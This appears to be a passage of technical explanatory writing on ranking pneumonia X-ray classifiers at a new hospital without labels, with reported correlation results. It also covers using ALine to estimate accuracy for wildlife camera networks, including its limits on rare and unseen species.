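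Their method sorts the new X-rays into groups by the model's predicted probability of pneumonia instead of measuring agreement between models. For each group, it trains one small classifier as if every X-ray in the group showed pneumonia and another as if none did, then tests both on labeled X-rays from the original hospital. A large difference between their results suggests that the group consists mostly of one class, which means the model has separated the classes well.

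With a small classifier trained on each model's features, the label-free ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the true ranking for all three source datasets, equivalent to swapping two neighboring models. Ranking by ID performance gave 1.000, 0.943 and 0.829. With only 100 labeled test images from one source, the label-free ranking averaged 0.911 and the ID ranking 0.749. So ID performance is a good guide when a hospital has thousands of labeled test images, and unlabeled images from the new site help most when it has few labeled ones. The study covers one disease and one new institution, and the method ranks models but doesn't estimate their accuracy.

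A wildlife survey could use ALine to estimate the share of photos its networks will classify correctly at new cameras. An estimate with an error of about three points would help the survey plan how much checking its staff will have to do. But it would be almost no guide to accuracy on rare species, which hardly affect plain accuracy. And if the new cameras photograph a species missing from the training data, every network will misclassify it, and the networks may agree on the same similar-looking animal.
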